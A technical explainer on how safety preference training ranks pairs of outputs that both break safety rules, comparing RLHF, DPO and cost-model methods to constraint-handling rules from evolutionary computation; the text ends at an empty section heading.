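# Ranking degrees of constraint violation when training on unsafe AI outputs

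## What does it mean to rank two unsafe outputs, and how often must training do it?

In the safety training of language models, a both-unsafe pair is two outputs to the same prompt that each break a safety constraint. An output can be an answer in a chat or an action the model takes as an agent. These pairs matter because much of safety training relies on comparisons, in which a person or another model marks the better of two outputs and training then shifts the model towards outputs like it. The choice is easy when only one output is unsafe (a mixed pair), but when both are unsafe, the output marked as better is still one the developers never want a user to see.

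Engineers faced a version of this problem decades ago. In evolutionary computation, a family of search methods modelled on natural selection, they often had to compare two candidate designs that both violated the constraints of the job. Researchers in that field have developed several ways to do this, some of which may suit language models, while others may do harm if applied to them.

*PKU-SafeRLHF* is a large public dataset of safety comparisons. The guide that Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) wrote for its annotators includes a user who asks what they could steal from a convenience store without anyone noticing. The unsafe answer in the guide, output A, names several kinds of small goods and suggests a way to carry them out unseen. A hypothetical output B mentions only that small items go missing most often, then adds that theft is a crime and that most shops have cameras. Both outputs help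 a thief, but A helps more and also answers the question more fully.

If training marks B as the winner, the model learns that a little help with theft is better than a lot. That is true, but the model may also wrongly learn that a little help with theft is a good answer. If the developers discard the pair, the model learns neither.

### How a comparison becomes training

The training data consists of preference pairs, each containing a prompt, two outputs, and a record of which output an annotator preferred. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of open models, annotators wrote a prompt, read two outputs from different variants of the model, and had to pick one. They also graded how strongly they preferred it, from "significantly better" to negligibly better or unsure.

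People cannot read every output that a model will produce during training, so developers first train a second model, the reward model, to imitate the annotators' choices. It takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number, r. The usual link between these numbers and the choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. As Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) set it out in *Safe RLHF*, the probability that an annotator prefers B to A depends only on the difference between the two scores:

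P(B preferred to A) = σ(r(B) − r(A)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, two points 88%, and five points more than 99%. To fit the reward model, developers minimise −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), averaged over all the pairs. This loss is 0.69 at a tie, 0.13 when the winner leads by two points and 2.13 when it trails by two, so the pairs that the reward model orders wrongly change it most. *Llama 2* also subtracts a margin from the difference, which is large when annotators saw a clear winner and small when they saw little difference. This drives the scores further apart on the clear cases.

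Next, in reinforcement learning, the policy (the model in training, treated as a probability distribution over outputs) produces an output, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring outputs more probable. To keep the policy near its starting point, Dai and colleagues subtract a penalty that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the reference model, a frozen earlier copy.

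Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, does without the reward model and adjusts the policy on the pairs themselves. In the standard form that *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026) gives, the loss for a pair in which B won is:

−log σ( β × ( log(π(B)/π_ref(B)) − log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) ) )

Here π is the probability that the policy gives an output, π_ref is the probability that the reference model gives it, and β sets how closely the policy keeps to the reference model. The loss has the same form as the reward model's, except that an output's score is now β times the log of π/π_ref. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026), a study of the order in which DPO should take its training pairs, sets β to 0.1. At that setting, a 73% preference for B means that the policy's odds of B against A are e^10, or about 22,000, times the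 reference model's. Small changes in the probability of each word can produce a factor this large, because the probability of a long answer is a product over hundreds of words.

Under both formulas, a both-unsafe pair shows which output should rank higher but not how high either should score. Adding 100 points to both r(A) and r(B) leaves the Bradley-Terry probability unchanged, and halving the policy's probability of both outputs leaves the DPO loss unchanged. A reward model that had seen only the preference for B over A could just as well score B at +5 as at −50. The missing information has to come from mixed pairs or from a separate safe-or-unsafe label on each output. Dai and colleagues use such labels to set the zero point of a second scoring model, the cost model.

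### Why a search with nothing feasible needs an order

An evolutionary algorithm searches for a good design by breeding candidate solutions. Coello Coello's survey, *Theoretical and Numerical Constraint-Handling Techniques used with Evolutionary Algorithms*, outlines the process. It starts with a population of candidates, which the program usually generates at random. An evaluation function gives each candidate a fitness. A selection procedure chooses the parents, and these produce the next generation through crossover, which mixes two candidates, and mutation, which alters one at random. The cycle then repeats.

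The engineer has an objective, such as minimizing the cost of a pressure vessel, and constraints, such as a minimum wall thickness. A candidate design is feasible if it satisfies every constraint and infeasible otherwise. Coello Coello points out that evolutionary algorithms have no built-in way to handle constraints. They optimize whatever fitness function they are given, so the engineer has to write the constraints into that function or into the rule that compares candidates.

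Deleting every infeasible candidate can work when feasible ones are plentiful. But in many of the problems people bring to these algorithms, finding even one feasible solution is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. The first generation may then contain no feasible candidates, and deletion would leave an empty population. Giving all of them the same low fitness is hardly better, because selection then cannot distinguish between candidates and the search has no direction.

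Coello Coello's survey describes a method by a researcher named Kuri that scored infeasible candidates only by the number of constraints they satisfied. With m constraints, s of them satisfied, and a constant K of one billion, the fitness was K − s × K/m, where lower is better. If there are four constraints, a candidate that breaks two of them scores 500 million, no matter how badly it breaks them. On one test function, the first generation held no feasible candidate, the scores were equal or nearly so, and the method needed another run of the evolutionary algorithm to supply a usable starting population. The survey also cites a guideline from Richardson and colleagues that penalties that only count broken constraints are unlikely to find any solution when constraints and feasible solutions are both few.

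So the field has a practical reason to rank infeasible candidates, because their order gives the search a direction. A design with a vessel wall 2% too thin is probably closer to an acceptable design than one with a wall 60% too thin, and its offspring have a better chance of being feasible.

The translation to language models is fairly direct. The prompt is the problem, outputs are candidates, helpfulness is the objective, and the safety rules are the constraints. But there are two differences. A language model can nearly always produce a feasible output, since it can refuse. And the engineer keeps only the best feasible candidate, while the developer releases the policy itself, along with any tendencies it learned from the comparisons.

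### Order among the unsafe, distance from the safe

How unsafe outputs rank against each other, and by how much, is a separate question from how far they all rank below safe outputs. A training method can get either one right and the other wrong.

We can give each output in the shoplifting example two scores. The helpfulness score, h, measures how well the output serves the request, ignoring safety. The violation score, v, measures how badly it breaks the constraints, with zero meaning safe. We also add a third output, S, which politely refuses.

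| Output | Helpfulness h | Violation v |
|---|---|---|
| A, the full answer | 9 | 6 |
| B, the vague answer | 5 | 2 |
| S, the refusal | 1 | 0 |

The values are invented, but the pattern is realistic. The order is A, B, S on helpfulness and the reverse on violation. Ji and colleagues give an example of such a pair, where a user wants to break into a government database and two outputs describe much the same attack. Both are labeled as severe harm, the highest of the dataset's three levels, but the annotators judged one output more helpful and the other safer. Their guide says annotators must rank two outputs by safety even when both are at the same level, unless the contents are very similar.

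Two reward models can agree on A and B but differ on S. The first scores S at 1, B at 0 and A at −1, and the second gives A and B the same scores but scores S at 10. On the both-unsafe pair, each gives B a 73% chance of beating A. On the mixed pair of S and B, the first gives the vague shoplifting tip a 27% chance of beating the refusal, and the second gives it about one chance in 22,000. A developer could not tell which of the two models they had from comparisons between A and B alone, however many they collected.

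Annotation rules often determine whether safe or unsafe outputs rank higher. The guide for *BeaverTails* (2023), an earlier dataset with rankings of several answers, requires annotators to rank unsafe answers below safe ones and treats any other order as a "logical error". *Llama 2* included no pair in which an annotator had preferred an unsafe output to a safe one. These rules set the direction of the gap but not its size, which determines how much extra helpfulness or how large a scoring error would lift B above S.

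### How common both-unsafe pairs are

*Safe RLHF* gives the most informative counts because it tracks one model through training. Dai and colleagues began with Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model that gave harmful answers to about half of their test prompts. They sampled three to six outputs per prompt, formed every pair, and had crowdworkers check each output against 14 categories of harm. They then trained the model on the results and repeated the process with the improved model, for three rounds in total. From the second round on, they added prompts that their staff had written to provoke harmful answers from the latest version.

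In round one, 13,687 pairs (44%) had two unsafe outputs, 4,837 were mixed, with one safe and one unsafe output, and 12,811 had two safe outputs. By round three, 1,973 pairs (6%) had two unsafe outputs, 3,688 were mixed, and 27,639 had two safe outputs.

A better policy produces fewer pairs in which both outputs are unsafe, but these pairs are still far more common than the overall rate of unsafe outputs would suggest. In round three, about 11% of the outputs in the pairs were unsafe. If those had been distributed at random, both outputs would have been unsafe in 1.3% of pairs, but the actual figure was more than four times that. Failures cluster by prompt, so a question that draws one unsafe output tends to draw another. Both-unsafe pairs are therefore concentrated on the prompts that the policy still handles badly, and a developer who wants to fix its responses to those prompts will keep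 encountering them.

*Llama 2*, though now dated, reports similar results. In its safety data, both responses were unsafe in 35% of pairs, both were safe in 47%, and the preferred response was safe and the other unsafe in 18%.

Kumar and colleagues report a much higher figure. They examined 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and found the preferred output unsafe in 82.2% of them. The rejected output was safe in only 2.1%, and 16.0% had a safe preferred output and an unsafe rejected one. By subtraction, both outputs were unsafe in about 81.9% of the pairs, and an unsafe output was preferred to a safe one in about 0.3%. The paper describes the dataset's safety labels as "effectively inverted", but only that 0.3% are true inversions. In most pairs, annotators were following their guide, which told them to name the safer of two unsafe outputs.

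The 82% figure depends on what counted as unsafe. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged the outputs against a policy on dangerous content, hate speech, sexually explicit material and harassment. The figure does not use the labels from the dataset's own annotators, who worked with 19 categories of harm. Kumar and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini as a judge on 200 outputs with human labels. It agreed with the humans on 93%, and in 13 of the 14 disagreements it passed an output that they had called unsafe. If it behaves the same way on this dataset, 82% is an undercount, but the 200 test outputs came from other models answering other prompts.

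Ji and colleagues report that the dataset's own labels split its 265,200 outputs 54% to 46% between safe and unsafe, so roughly half are unsafe whichever share is which. The figures from Kumar and colleagues imply that about 90% of the outputs in their sample are unsafe. Ordinary labelling noise is unlikely to explain a difference of that size. Either the judge was stricter than the annotators, or the 43,452 pairs in the sample were unusually harmful compared with the full dataset of 166,800. The paper does not explain how the pairs were chosen. The 82% is best read as the result for one selection of pairs under one judge, and it is probably higher than the figure for the whole dataset.

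The same judge, using the same policy, labeled both responses unsafe in only about 4.8% of the 49,388 single-turn pairs in HH-RLHF, an older dataset from Anthropic.

| Collection | Both safe | Mixed | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues, round 1 | 41% | 15% | 44% |
| Dai and colleagues, round 2 | 62% | 18% | 21% |
| Dai and colleagues, round 3 | 83% | 11% | 6% |
| *Llama 2* | 47% | 18% | 35% |
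| PKU-SafeRLHF, judged by Kumar and colleagues | 2% | 16% | 82% |
| HH-RLHF, judged by Kumar and colleagues | 85% | 10% | 5% |

The share of both-unsafe pairs runs from 5% to 82%, so no single number describes how often they occur. Mixed pairs, the ones with an obvious right answer, are the minority wherever developers sample outputs and compare them. Their share, shown in the middle column, varies much less and never reaches a fifth of the total. *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) counts 51,166 mixed pairs among the more than 300,000 in an earlier release of PKU-SafeRLHF, which is also less than a fifth. The paper used only those pairs from the release to train a safety reward model, and added pairs from other sources.

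Developers can also avoid ranking two unsafe outputs in the training data by never pairing them. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a recent open model from the chipmaker Nvidia, the team paired one safe output with one unsafe output for each harmful prompt. They obtained the unsafe outputs with jailbreak templates (wording that gets a model past its safeguards) or by prompting directly and keeping what a safety classifier flagged. A reward model trained on such pairs will still score any output it receives. When the policy produces unsafe outputs A and B on separate attempts during reinforcement learning, their scores rank them. The reward model extrapolates that ranking from comparisons in which the unsafe output always lost to a safe one.

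## How can the degree of a violation be measured?

The shoplifting example used invented violation scores, 6 for the full answer and 2 for the vague one. A rule that ranks unsafe outputs by how unsafe they are needs actual scores, or at least an order that most people would accept. Nobody can calculate how far an answer about theft breaks a constraint, as engineers can for a design, so developers train a model to estimate what human judges would think of the answer.

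### Violations that engineers can calculate

An engineer usually writes a constraint as an inequality, g(x) ≤ 0, where x is the design. The violation is the amount by which g(x) exceeds zero, or zero if the design satisfies the constraint. If a vessel wall must be at least 10 mm thick and a design makes it 8 mm, the violation is 2 mm. Equality constraints almost never hold exactly, so engineers allow a small tolerance. *A Generic Framework for Constrained Optimization Using Genetic Algorithms* (Venkatraman and Yen, 2005) sets it at 0.001.

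Most designs have several constraints, so to rank two designs an engineer has to combine several violations into one number. Adding them up fails when they are measured in different units, as Garcia (2018) explains for a seabed pipeline in *Algoritmos evolutivos aplicados a problemas envolvendo funções computacionalmente custosas em domínios restritos*, a thesis on engineering design. One constraint limits the slope in degrees, another sets the tightest bend in metres, and a third counts the obstacles that the route crosses. Their sum has no meaning of its own, and the constraint with the largest numbers determines the ranking.

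When violations are added together, the choice of units can change which design looks worse, as two designs from a small worked example by Garcia show. Design P breaks one constraint by 6.24 and another by 340,000. Design Q breaks them by 3.1 and 430,000. The sums are about 340,006 and 430,003, so P looks milder, and the first constraint has no effect on the ranking. If the engineer states the second constraint in units 100,000 times larger, the sums become 9.64 and 7.4, and Q looks milder, although neither design has changed. Squaring each violation before adding makes one large breach count for more than several small ones, but it also makes the constraint with the larger numbers dominate the sum even more.

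Venkatraman and Yen remove the units by dividing each violation by the largest violation of that constraint in the current population, then combine the results into a score between 0 and 1. The largest violations in Garcia's population are 7.8 and 430,000, which gives P a score of 0.80 and Q a score of 0.70. But the score depends on the other designs present. If a new design breaks the first constraint by 78, P drops to 0.44 and Q only to 0.52, so P again ranks as milder. A developer who rescaled violations within each batch of sampled outputs would have the same problem.

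Garcia's own method, Multiple Constraint Ranking, ranks the population on each constraint separately and on the number of constraints broken, then adds up each design's ranks. The table applies all three methods to P, Q and a third design, R, with a third constraint included. Lower numbers mean milder violations.

| Design | Three violations | Plain sum | Divided by the largest | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
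| P | 6.24; 340,000; 0.002 | 340,006 | 0.55 | 15 |
| Q | 3.1; 430,000; 0.0012 | 430,003 | 0.48 | 14 |
| R | 7.8; 0; 0.03 | 7.83 | 0.58 | 13 |

The three methods produce three different orders, even though the measurements are exact and undisputed. R is the mildest violation under two methods and the worst under the third. In Garcia's tests against six other methods, all within the same genetic algorithm, the sum of ranks did best on problems whose constraints differ greatly in magnitude. However, ranking discards the size of each violation, so a narrow miss and a gross breach can have adjacent ranks.

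Even an exact measurement of a single violation can be misleading. Venkatraman and Yen point out that when a constraint is nonlinear, a design may violate it only slightly and still need a large change to become feasible. In a search, the size of that change matters more than the size of the violation.

### A learned cost with a zero point

For language models, the raw material is human comparison, and comparisons alone leave the overall level of the scores open.

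Developers often add a small penalty on the squared scores to keep training stable. This penalty also sets the absolute level of the scores, but incorrectly when both outputs in a pair are unsafe. If their scores must differ by 2, the sum of the squares is smallest at +1 and −1, which puts the milder output on the safe side of zero.

The cost model of Dai and colleagues solves this with a second kind of label. It gives each output a cost, C, which is higher for more harmful outputs. Annotators compare two outputs for harm, and they also label each one as safe or unsafe. The label enters the loss as a sign, s, which is +1 for an unsafe output and −1 for a safe one. For each pair, training minimises:

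−log σ( C(worse) − C(milder) ) − log σ( s(worse) × C(worse) ) − log σ( s(milder) × C(milder) )

The first term is the ordinary comparison. The other two push the costs of unsafe outputs above zero and those of safe outputs below it. Suppose the model gives the full shoplifting answer a cost of 2 and the vague one a cost of 1. The three terms are then 0.31, 0.13 and 0.31, for a total of 0.75. If both costs fall by 3, to −1 and −2, the comparison term stays at 0.31, but the other two rise to 1.31 and 2.13, bringing the total to 3.75. Training therefore moves both costs back above zero.

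Dai and colleagues interpret the sign terms as comparisons with an imagined output that lies on the border between safe and unsafe and has a cost of zero. An unsafe label then means the output is more harmful than the borderline one, and a safe label means it is less harmful. Nobody has to write the borderline output, because the formula uses only its cost.

Under this interpretation, the cost measures how certain it is that an annotator would judge the output worse than the borderline, which can differ from how much harm the output does. By the formula, a cost of 2 means an 88% chance of that judgment. An answer that everyone recognises as a petty breach could therefore have a higher cost than one that might get somebody killed but divides the annotators. Comparisons within a single prompt counteract this, because annotators see both answers and say which is worse. But no annotator compares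 answers to different prompts, such as the shoplifting tip and an answer about poisons, so only the safe-or-unsafe labels link their costs.

In practice, the cost seems to carry more information than its loss function guarantees. Ji and colleagues asked people to grade the safety of individual outputs. The costs fell as the grades rose and crossed zero between grades 3 and 4, the annotators' boundary between unsafe and safe. There is also some evidence that the comparisons matter. When Dai and colleagues replaced the cost with the raw output of a classifier trained only to distinguish safe from unsafe, the policy became harmless much less efficiently.

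The cost models of Dai and colleagues were better at separating safe outputs from unsafe ones than at ranking outputs by how unsafe they were. They classified outputs as safe or unsafe with 96% accuracy in the first round of training and about 85% in the two later rounds. Across the three rounds, they put 74% to 76% of test pairs in the same order as the annotators. Some of the ranking errors may come from the labels, since crowdworkers agreed with each other on the safety ranking only 67% of the time.

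### One output under stricter and looser rules

Grades can also come from the wording of the rules, because the same output can break a strict rule and pass a lenient one. Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, use this to produce graded training data without human graders. Their Configurable Safety Reward Model takes a written safety policy and a conversation, and scores the last response against the policy. The score is z = log(P(safe)/P(unsafe)), where P(safe) and P(unsafe) are the probabilities the model gives to the words "safe" and "unsafe" as its verdict.

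The data is built one category of harm at a time. For violence, for example, a language model lists common subcategories, such as severed body parts, and sorts them from most to least severe. A model then writes a series of guidelines. The most lenient forbids only the worst subcategory, the next forbids the worst two, and so on. Each guideline should catch everything the more lenient ones catch, but the model that writes them does not always follow instructions, and some guidelines catch less than a more lenient one.

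Jiang and colleagues therefore test each pair of guidelines on real conversations. A classifier applies both guidelines, and they count how many of the n conversations that break the lenient one also break the strict one. If the intended order is right, this count, k, should be close to n. A small sample could give a high k/n by chance, so they compute a Clopper-Pearson lower bound, which is the smallest true share that fits the count at 95% confidence. They keep the pair only if this bound exceeds 0.95. If all n conversations also break the strict guideline, n must be at least 59, because 0.95 to the power of 59 is just under 0.05. If all but one do, n must be at least 93.

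Each surviving pair of guidelines becomes a training example, with the same conversation shown once with the strict guideline and once with the lenient one. The model is trained to score the conversation as less safe under the strict guideline by minimising −log σ( z(lenient) − z(strict) ). The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, presumably by mistake, because that would train the model to score the conversation as safer under the strict guideline.

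Two of the researchers also read 100 of the surviving pairs, and the intended order held in 85% of them. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two raters on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.7. The 95% threshold did not prevent the 15% shortfall because the statistical test covers one classifier's verdicts on a sample of conversations, while the researchers judged the wording.

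Jiang and colleagues then measured how often several models ordered pairs correctly. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | BeaverTails guidelines | Safe RLHF outputs | WildGuardMix guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 0.651 | 0.594 | 0.532 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.605 | 0.642 | 0.598 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 0.640 | 0.590 | 0.580 |
| Configurable model, full version | 0.782 | 0.763 | 0.648 |
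| With graded guidelines only | 0.762 | 0.766 | 0.657 |
| With no generated policies | 0.583 | 0.661 | 0.574 |

LlamaGuard and ShieldGemma are safety classifiers, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is the general model the new one started from. The full version was also trained on policies with whole categories added or removed, which helped it elsewhere but made little difference here.

In the BeaverTails and WildGuardMix sets, each pair consists of the same output under two different guidelines. A score of 0.782 on these sets shows that the model can detect stricter wording, but not that it can pick the milder of two outputs under one policy, as a both-unsafe pair requires. Only the Safe RLHF set, drawn from the data of Dai and colleagues, compares different outputs. The model scored 0.763 on that set, well above the baselines, though it had trained on pairs from the same collection. The original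 cost models scored about the same on their own test pairs, so the ordering of outputs does not seem to have become much more accurate since 2023.

The graded guidelines are ordered by strictness, but the order doesn't show how far apart they are. Jiang and colleagues tested requiring a minimum gap between the strict and lenient scores when training a smaller model. The model's F1 score (which balances missed violations against false alarms) on CoSApien, a benchmark of unusual policies, fell from 0.890 with no required gap to 0.842 with a gap of 0.5 and 0.757 with a gap of 1. The researchers attribute the drop to the statistical test, which establishes which guideline is stricter but not by how much.

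They also cite good calibration as support for their severity ordering. A reward model is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the responses it scores at 0.7 are safe. On BeaverTails, the generated policies cut the calibration error from 0.056 to 0.017. But calibration, like the cost of Dai and colleagues, concerns how likely an output is to break the rules, so even a perfectly calibrated model could give the same score to a possible insult and a possible bomb recipe. The series of guidelines might be more useful for measuring degree directly, since a developer could count how many of them forbid an output.

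### Minor, moderate and severe

Ji and colleagues graded harm more plainly, with three levels. They define each level by who suffers and who would have to respond.

- Minor harm causes slight discomfort or a small, local effect, and the people involved can deal with it themselves.
- Moderate harm may injure or even kill individuals, and it requires a government or professional agency to step in.
- Severe harm strikes groups, with mass casualties or large economic or environmental losses, and recovery takes national or international resources.

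The scale mostly measures how many people an event affects, and a single death counts as moderate. The definitions are also not entirely consistent. Minor harm is defined as breaking no law, but its examples include leaving a restaurant without paying and small-scale extortion online.

Three levels are usually too few to rank two outputs to the same prompt. The team had a language model write prompts at each level, so the subject of the question largely determines the level of any answer that complies. Judging by the restaurant example, both answers to the shoplifter would probably count as minor, and only the annotators' separate ranking of the pair by harm would distinguish them.

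A classifier trained on the labels performed worst on minor harm. Its F1 score was 0.93 for telling unsafe outputs from safe ones, 0.81 for moderate harm, 0.67 for severe harm and 0.49 for minor harm. It found fewer than half of the minor cases. This matters for training methods that treat mild violations differently from both safe outputs and serious violations, because the automatic label is least reliable for mild violations.

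### How far raters agree on severity

People agree more about what kind of harm something is than about how severe it is. Four annotators rated prompts for *DisaBench* (2026), a benchmark of harms to disabled people. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement like kappa but for any number of raters, was 0.86 for type of disability, 0.63 for harmfulness and between 0.43 and 0.56 for severity.

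The same annotators ranked whole categories of harm almost identically. One rater's median harm rating was 2 and another's was 4, but their category rankings had a correlation of 0.99. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, offer a model that would explain this pattern. In this model, each item has a true severity that nobody can observe. Each rater's perception of severity rises with the true severity, but at a different rate for different raters, and each rater then turns that perception into a grade. Two raters whose perceptions rise at different rates will give different grades but still tend to agree on which item is worse.

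This favours comparisons over grades, provided the raters are sensitive to severity at all. Mishra and colleagues test separately whether raters give violations higher grades than acceptable items and whether they use the grades in between consistently, so that each higher grade means a violation is more likely. A rater can do the first without the second, in which case the grades show which outputs are unsafe but cannot rank them by severity.

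Where on the scale raters disagree also matters. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), people rated the harmfulness of model responses on a five-point scale. They disagreed most often over whether a response was "not at all" or "mildly" harmful, and almost never gave the same response ratings at opposite ends of the scale. That would be reassuring for ranking pairs of unsafe responses, since most of the confusion is over whether a response is harmful at all. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) is less reassuring. Its 17 raters had a high overall alpha of 0.80, but for one of the four models, Pixtral 12B, over 20% of the disagreements were at the upper end of the scale, over how severe a serious harm was.

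Preparation helps labellers agree, at least for some kinds of label. For *Code Red! On the Harmfulness of Applying Off-the-shelf Large Language Models* (2025), three researchers discussed the definitions and chose examples before they labelled 1,000 responses to programming requests, and they reached an alpha of 0.95. But their labels recorded visible features, such as whether the response refused, warned or answered. Judging how much damage an answer could do is harder, and discussing definitions would not remove all of the difficulty.

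Model judges tend to agree with each other more than people do, which can make them seem more accurate than they are. *Rating the Raters* (2026) compared human raters with nine language models on ten questions about hateful comments. Agreement within each group, measured by alpha, was higher among the models on nine of the ten questions. On whether a comment was hate speech, alpha was 0.86 for the models and 0.66 for people. But the models' agreement with the median human answer was lowest on that question, with an average kappa of 0.70.

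A high percentage of agreement can mislead too. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a language model graded the harm in 100 counselling dialogues from 1 to 5, with 2 or more counting as harmful. It agreed with human annotators in 78% to 87% of cases, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.33 to 0.39. When most of the sample is harmful, a judge that nearly always answers "harmful" will usually be right. The kappa values imply that chance alone would have produced agreement in roughly two-thirds to four-fifths of cases. These figures measure agreement only on whether a dialogue was harmful, not on how harmful it was.

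### Harms of different kinds

Suppose one output gives the shoplifter a vague tip and another refuses to help but insults the user. It is hard to say which violation is worse, because they are of different kinds. Engineers have the same problem when they need to add degrees to metres, though they can measure each quantity exactly.

In the method of Dai and colleagues, annotators check each output against 14 categories of harm, but then give a single ranking for each pair of outputs, and the cost model learns a single number. Each annotator has to decide how to weigh theft against insult, and the data does not record how they did it. The severity levels of Ji and colleagues make this weighing more explicit. In their examples, copyright violations are never severe and human trafficking is never minor, so a developer who disagrees with how the scale compares kinds of harm can at least see what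 to change.

Scoring each category separately and adding the scores would make the weights explicit, but categories of harm overlap. Ji and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between their labels for economic crime and white-collar crime, and a significant association between privacy violation and cybercrime. An answer about embezzlement could therefore be scored twice and rank as worse than an equally harmful answer that fits only one category.

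A developer can also avoid trading off violations in one category against those in another, by counting one output as milder only if it is no worse in any category and better in at least one. The tip and the insult then can't be ranked against each other, and the developer could leave the pair out of the comparison data. Venkatraman and Yen doubt that this is an efficient way to handle constraints in engineering, partly because the computation grows with the number of constraints. It may work better for pairs of unsafe outputs. Two outputs to the same prompt usually concern the same subject and break the same rule, so most pairs could still be ranked.

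Either approach needs annotators to judge each kind of harm separately, and narrow questions may produce more consistent scores than one broad grade. *Rating the Raters* uses ten narrow questions on points such as insult, humiliation and calls for violence, and human alpha on them ranged from 0.54 to 0.81. When the answers were combined into one score per comment, however, the human and model scores ranked 5,990 comments in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.92.

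## Should the smaller violation always win?

Once every output has a violation score, the obvious way to rank two unsafe outputs is to put the lower score first. Engineers have used this rule widely since 2000, when Kalyanmoy Deb of the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur published it as one of three rules for comparing candidate designs:

- A feasible design beats an infeasible one.
- Between two feasible designs, the one with the better objective wins.
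- Between two infeasible designs, the one with the smaller total violation wins.

In the shoplifting example, the refusal S is the only safe output, so it ranks first. B has a violation score of 2 and A has 6, so B ranks second. A's high helpfulness doesn't affect this order.

### Why Deb left the objective out

Deb and Agrawal's *A Niched-Penalty Approach for Constraint Handling in Genetic Algorithms* gives a practical reason for ignoring the objective value of an infeasible design. Once a designer finds that a design breaks a constraint, they won't bother to work out its cost, because nobody can build it.

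The algorithm draws two designs at a time from the population and breeds from the one with the better score, so only the order of the scores matters. A feasible design's score is its objective value, where lower is better. An infeasible design's score is f_max plus its total violation, where f_max is the worst objective value among the feasible designs in the population. Every infeasible design therefore scores worse than every feasible one. The engineer doesn't have to choose a penalty weight, because multiplying all the violations by ten would leave the order unchanged.

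Deb and Agrawal tried this on a problem in which only 0.7% of the search space is feasible. Of 50 runs, 29 ended within 1% of the best possible objective value, and all 50 found a feasible design. An older method by Powell and Skolnick, which unlike theirs needs a penalty weight, came that close in 17 runs and found nothing feasible in 11. In one run it got stuck on an infeasible design, apparently because that design's objective value of 0.42 was far better than the 13.59 of the best feasible design.

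In *Constraint-handling in nature-inspired numerical optimization*, Mezura-Montes and Coello Coello (2011) count Deb's rules among the most popular and effective methods, but warn that they can make a search settle too early on a poor design. A related method by Venkatraman and Yen had this problem on some tests because it considered only violations until it found a feasible design. The equivalent problem in a language model would be learning that refusing is the quickest way to be safe, and not improving further. Comparisons between safe outputs should counteract this if the training data has enough of them.

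Deb's scores are less suitable for reinforcement learning, which responds to the size of the gaps between scores as well as their order. For helpfulness, where higher is better, an unsafe output would score the lowest safe h minus its own v, so S would score 1, B −1 and A −5. But an output with a violation of 0.01 would score 0.99, and the Bradley-Terry model would give the refusal only a 50.2% chance of beating it. Training would then hardly favour the refusal, even though the order would be correct.

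### A tolerance that shrinks

Takahama and Sakai's epsilon-constrained method, described in *A Comparison of Constraint Handling Techniques for Dynamic Constrained Optimization Problems* (Ameca-Alducin, Hasani-Shoreh and colleagues, 2018), is more lenient than Deb's rules. If two designs' violations are equal, or both are at or below a tolerance, ε, the design with the better objective value wins. Otherwise, the one with the smaller violation wins. The engineer starts with a generous tolerance and gradually reduces it, so that useful designs just outside the limits are kept early in the search.

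With ε at zero this is Deb's order, with the objective as a tie-breaker. (Stochastic ranking, which sometimes ignores violations at random, also gives Deb's order if the probability of ignoring them is zero.) The three shoplifting outputs change places as the tolerance falls:

| Tolerance ε | Order, best first |
|---|---|
| 7 | A, B, S |
| 3 | B, S, A |
| 0 | S, B, A |

These early rankings are harmless in engineering, but a language model keeps what it learned from them unless later comparisons undo it. With the tolerance at 3, training would reward the vague shoplifting tip over the refusal, just as it would if the developers had told annotators to label mild violations as safe.

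The epsilon method's advantage over Deb's rules may also be small. Ameca-Alducin and colleagues compared four techniques on 14 test problems whose objective or constraints could change during the search. Deb's rules and the epsilon method had the lowest errors overall, and neither was clearly better. The error measure favoured strictness, though, because it used the worst design in the population whenever the best design found was infeasible.

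### Safe first, in training data

Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025) applied Deb's order to language models, apparently without knowing it, in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*. They used it as a simple baseline for their own method and named it DPO-safe-first. The baseline uses PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset in which annotators ranked each pair of outputs separately for helpfulness and harm. If both outputs are safe, the more helpful one wins; otherwise, the less harmful one wins.

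The formula in the paper's appendix is slightly ambiguous. Its condition for using the harm ranking covers only pairs with at least one safe output, but the word "otherwise" appears beside it, and the main text applies the harm ranking whenever the outputs are not both safe. So when both outputs were unsafe, the milder one was almost certainly preferred.

GPT-4o scored the trained models' answers from 1 to 10. The table compares the baseline with the method of Dai and colleagues, which Liang and colleagues ran on the same three models.

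| Model | Harmlessness, safe-first | Harmlessness, Dai and colleagues | Helpfulness, safe-first | Helpfulness, Dai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.4 | 7.5 | 5.3 | 5.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.5 | 8.4 | 5.6 | 5.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 6.3 | 8.5 | 4.9 | 3.4 |

A cost model gave a similar result. The smallest model's average cost fell from 2.27 to 0.17 during preference training, and the other two safe-first models ended at about 0.45. All three averages stayed above zero, which is the unsafe side, while the method of Dai and colleagues brought the averages well below zero. However, the baseline refused far fewer harmless questions on Llama-3.1-8B, 7% against 21%.

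One possible reason is that DPO-safe-first learned only from pairs, whereas Dai and colleagues had a cost model with a zero point. But Dai and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, which took 19 hours of training instead of one, and that could explain much of the difference. Liang and colleagues did not train a version without the both-unsafe pairs, so it is unclear from these results whether those pairs helped or hurt.

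### The worst fault in a driving clip

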